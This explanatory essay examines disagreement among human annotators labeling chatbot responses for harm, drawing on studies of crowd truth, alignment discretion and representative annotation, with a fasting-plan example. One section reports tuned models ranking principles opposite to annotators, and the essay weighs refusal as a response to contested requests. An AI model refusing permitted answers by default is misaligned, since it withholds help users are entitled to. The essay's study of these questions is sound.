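Disagreement is still useful when annotators are applying a rule. Röttger and colleagues treat it as a sign that someone applied the guidelines incorrectly or that the guidelines are inadequate. Developers often can't tell which, because annotators usually don't record the guideline behind each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out this problem and proposes recording the guidelines along with the label. If three annotators cited a ban on extreme diets and two cited an exception for responses with safety warnings, the developer would know that two of its guidelines conflict.

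Written rules can also come from people other than the developer. Coyne discusses Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative group of outsiders chooses principles and a language model applies them. The model then extends that group's judgment instead of the designers'. High agreement in applying the principles would be desirable even if the people who chose them had disagreed.

### Is there a preference to preserve?

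Researchers who see disagreement as information reject the assumption that every item has one right label. Röttger and colleagues use Aroyo and Welty's 2015 idea of "crowd truth" to mean the distribution of annotators' labels. Comparing a model's prediction with this distribution can help estimate how acceptable users would find the prediction. Röttger and colleagues also cite two 2021 papers in which Basile and colleagues warn that combining labels can hide informative disagreement and discard minority beliefs. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank argues that genuine variation affects modelling and evaluation as well as the dataset.

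The standard measurement view treats each judgment as a true value plus error, so combining judgments should bring the label closer to the truth. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is reasonable when annotators understand the question the same way, have stable views, and can report them without distortion, and say that disagreement is then mostly random error.

Two annotators can understand "harmful" in the same way, hold stable views and report them accurately, yet disagree about how much risk an adult should be free to take. Treating their disagreement as error requires a reason to think they should have given the same answer. The designers' policy or a medical fact could provide that reason, but a survey of opinions does not.

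Ghafouri and colleagues also challenge people who want to preserve disagreement. They argue that a developer should ask whether the annotators have preferences at all before asking how to represent two opposing ones. If the dissenters would change their votes after rereading the fasting plan, a soft label of 0.6 would record a division of opinion that might not exist.

They recommend that developers exclude or give less weight to answers with no preference behind them, improve the question when people construct preferences on the spot, and fix the task when it distorts their answers. Methods that preserve disagreement are most appropriate for the genuine preferences that remain.

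One objection is that a better noise model could handle all of this, for instance by estimating each annotator's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a single noise model would fail to distinguish problems that need different solutions. A more complex model might separate them, but it would need repeated questions or written explanations in addition to the five votes.

The advice to discount inconsistent annotators works better when their judgments serve as evidence than when the annotators have the authority to decide. An unreliable witness reasonably gets less weight, but elections don't exclude voters who might change their minds next week. If a developer has promised that a representative group will decide, removing its inconsistent members could take away votes they were entitled to cast. The developer could instead give everyone more information and time before the vote.

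### How much freedom do annotators have?

Even clear principles can leave annotators with a choice. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this freedom "alignment discretion" and compares it to judges' discretion. For the fasting plan, a principle of helping the user might favour answering, while a principle of avoiding harm might favour a refusal. An annotator who picks one response decides which principle takes priority. Unlike an annotator, a judge would usually have to give reasons for such a decision, and a higher court could review it.

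The researchers sort pairs of responses into three cases:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** different principles favour different responses.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which response, if any, each of 21 principles favoured in pairs from two datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles conflicted on only 15–20% of pairs. Where there was a consensus among the principles, human annotators chose the other response 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF.

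Buyl and colleagues overstate the case when they call these choices arbitrary. The principles came from the Collective Constitutional AI project, and the study does not show that the annotators were trying to follow them. A single principle is also enough for a consensus if the other 20 are neutral, and an annotator who was asked about harm has no obvious reason to choose a response that only "be helpful" favours. GPT-4o supplied the judgments behind the consensus, and it can make mistakes too. Its own preferences disagreed with the consensus less than 1% of the time, partly because both came from the same model.

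The conflicts are more informative about what annotators value. For each pair of principles, the researchers calculated

priority of X over Y = conflicts in which the annotator sided with X / all conflicts between X and Y

They then fitted a score to each principle, much as a Bradley-Terry model scores responses. In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked near the top, while being helpful and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom. This ranking is consistent with the annotators' task, which was to identify harmful responses.

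No principle won every conflict, which Buyl and colleagues interpret as people making full use of their discretion. But the analysis treats all the annotators of a dataset as one person. If 60% of them always put safety first and 40% always put free speech first, safety would win 60% of the time. The same would happen if every annotator weighed the two principles case by case and chose safety 60% of the time. As with soft labels, telling the two cases apart would require each annotator's own choices.

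The researchers also tested whether models learn the same priorities. Two reward models trained on Anthropic's data ranked 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human annotators. For language models tuned with those reward models, the figures were 71% and 44%. These higher figures may partly reflect the test method, since the language models had to say which of two responses they preferred. One of them, based on Llama-3, chose against the consensus about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than guessing. Its answers may therefore be weak evidence of the priorities behind its ordinary responses.

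### When stable disagreement misleads

Annotators who dissent consistently can still be wrong. The two people who called the fasting plan harmless might believe it is safe for someone who takes insulin, and might say so again next week. But fasting while taking insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, so their consistency would not make the plan safe. Majorities can be wrong about facts too. Anthropic's researchers did not expect crowdworkers to check facts thoroughly, and found that the workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

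A mistaken vote can still be evidence of what people believe. If many users think fasting while taking insulin is safe, the chatbot should probably explain the danger clearly. The developer can use such votes to identify what the chatbot needs to explain, without training it to repeat the mistake.

Disagreement caused by unclear instructions can also look like a difference in values. Three of five annotators might take "harmful" to mean "could injure someone", while the other two take it to mean "intended to hurt someone". They could then label a plan differently even if all five agree that it is risky and well-meant. Repeating the question would not reveal the misunderstanding.

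Separate questions can help. In *Safe RLHF*, they raised crowdworkers' agreement with the researchers as well as with each other.

But a clearer definition can hide a real disagreement. If the developer defines "harmful" as "could injure someone", all five annotators may answer yes, even though two of them think adults should be free to take the risk. The developer can keep that disagreement visible by asking separately whether the plan could injure someone and whether the chatbot should provide it.

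A dataset that keeps every annotator's vote can still misrepresent the public if the annotators don't include some groups. Nineteen of InstructGPT's roughly 40 annotators answered a voluntary demographic survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and none was 65 or older. If the full group also had nobody that old, keeping every vote would not have shown what older people thought.

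Suppose 90% of older people find the fasting plan harmful, compared with 40% of everyone else. If older people make up 30% of the population, 55% of the population finds the plan harmful. If they make up only 5% of annotators, about 43% of annotators do, and the majority reverses. A developer who knows annotators' ages could give the older ones more weight, but with 100 annotators the estimate for older people would rest on five individuals, and if there were no older annotators, weighting could not recover their views.

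Matching the population is not always the right goal either. Coyne distinguishes representation (matching the population's makeup) from diversity (including a wide range of relevant experience). People who have had an eating disorder may notice a danger in the fasting plan that others miss. A developer who wants to know whether the plan could cause harm may want several of them among the annotators, but a proportional sample of five would probably include none.

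### Who decides what the vote means?

Even with an accurate survey of the whole population, the developer would still have to decide how the chatbot should respond. If 60% of people find the fasting plan harmful, the chatbot could refuse, give the plan with stronger warnings, or first ask about the user's health. Knowing what people think doesn't establish whether a majority should control what one adult can read, or whether the other 40% should get the answer they want.

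Coyne proposes choosing the annotators' role according to the kind of question:

- **Facts**, such as whether a medication dose is correct, call for evidence from people who can judge them.
- **Community standards**, such as whether a word is offensive, call for evidence about the population's views.
- **Style**, such as whether the chatbot sounds excited or neutral, can follow the designers' judgment, because the company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks.
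- **Political controversies**, such as whether the chatbot should say who won a disputed election, call for representatives with authority.

In the election example, Coyne acknowledges that there is a fact about who won, but argues that whether the chatbot should state it or refuse to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy. Someone who thinks that a chatbot should always state well-established facts would object to letting a majority vote for it to refuse, because they don't think its duty to inform people should be open to a vote at all.

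Giving annotators authority also affects who is responsible for the result. The developer remains clearly responsible for what the model does when annotators extend the designers' judgment, but when they act as representatives, the developer can say it had good reason not to interfere. Coyne warns that a company could abuse this by choosing annotators who agree with its staff and presenting their decision as the public's.

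His main recommendation is to divide a broad judgment such as "harmful" into separate questions and collect the answers to each one differently. For the fasting plan, doctors could assess the medical risk, a representative survey could measure how many people object, and the designers could choose the tone. This would cost more, and the answers could still conflict. The doctors might consider the plan acceptable for most healthy adults while most of the public wanted the chatbot to refuse.

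Coyne leaves open how much weight each answer should get. He suggests applying the same framework again, by asking whether designers, evidence or representatives should resolve the conflict. But someone has to answer that question too, and it will be the developer unless the developer has agreed to be bound by someone else's decision.
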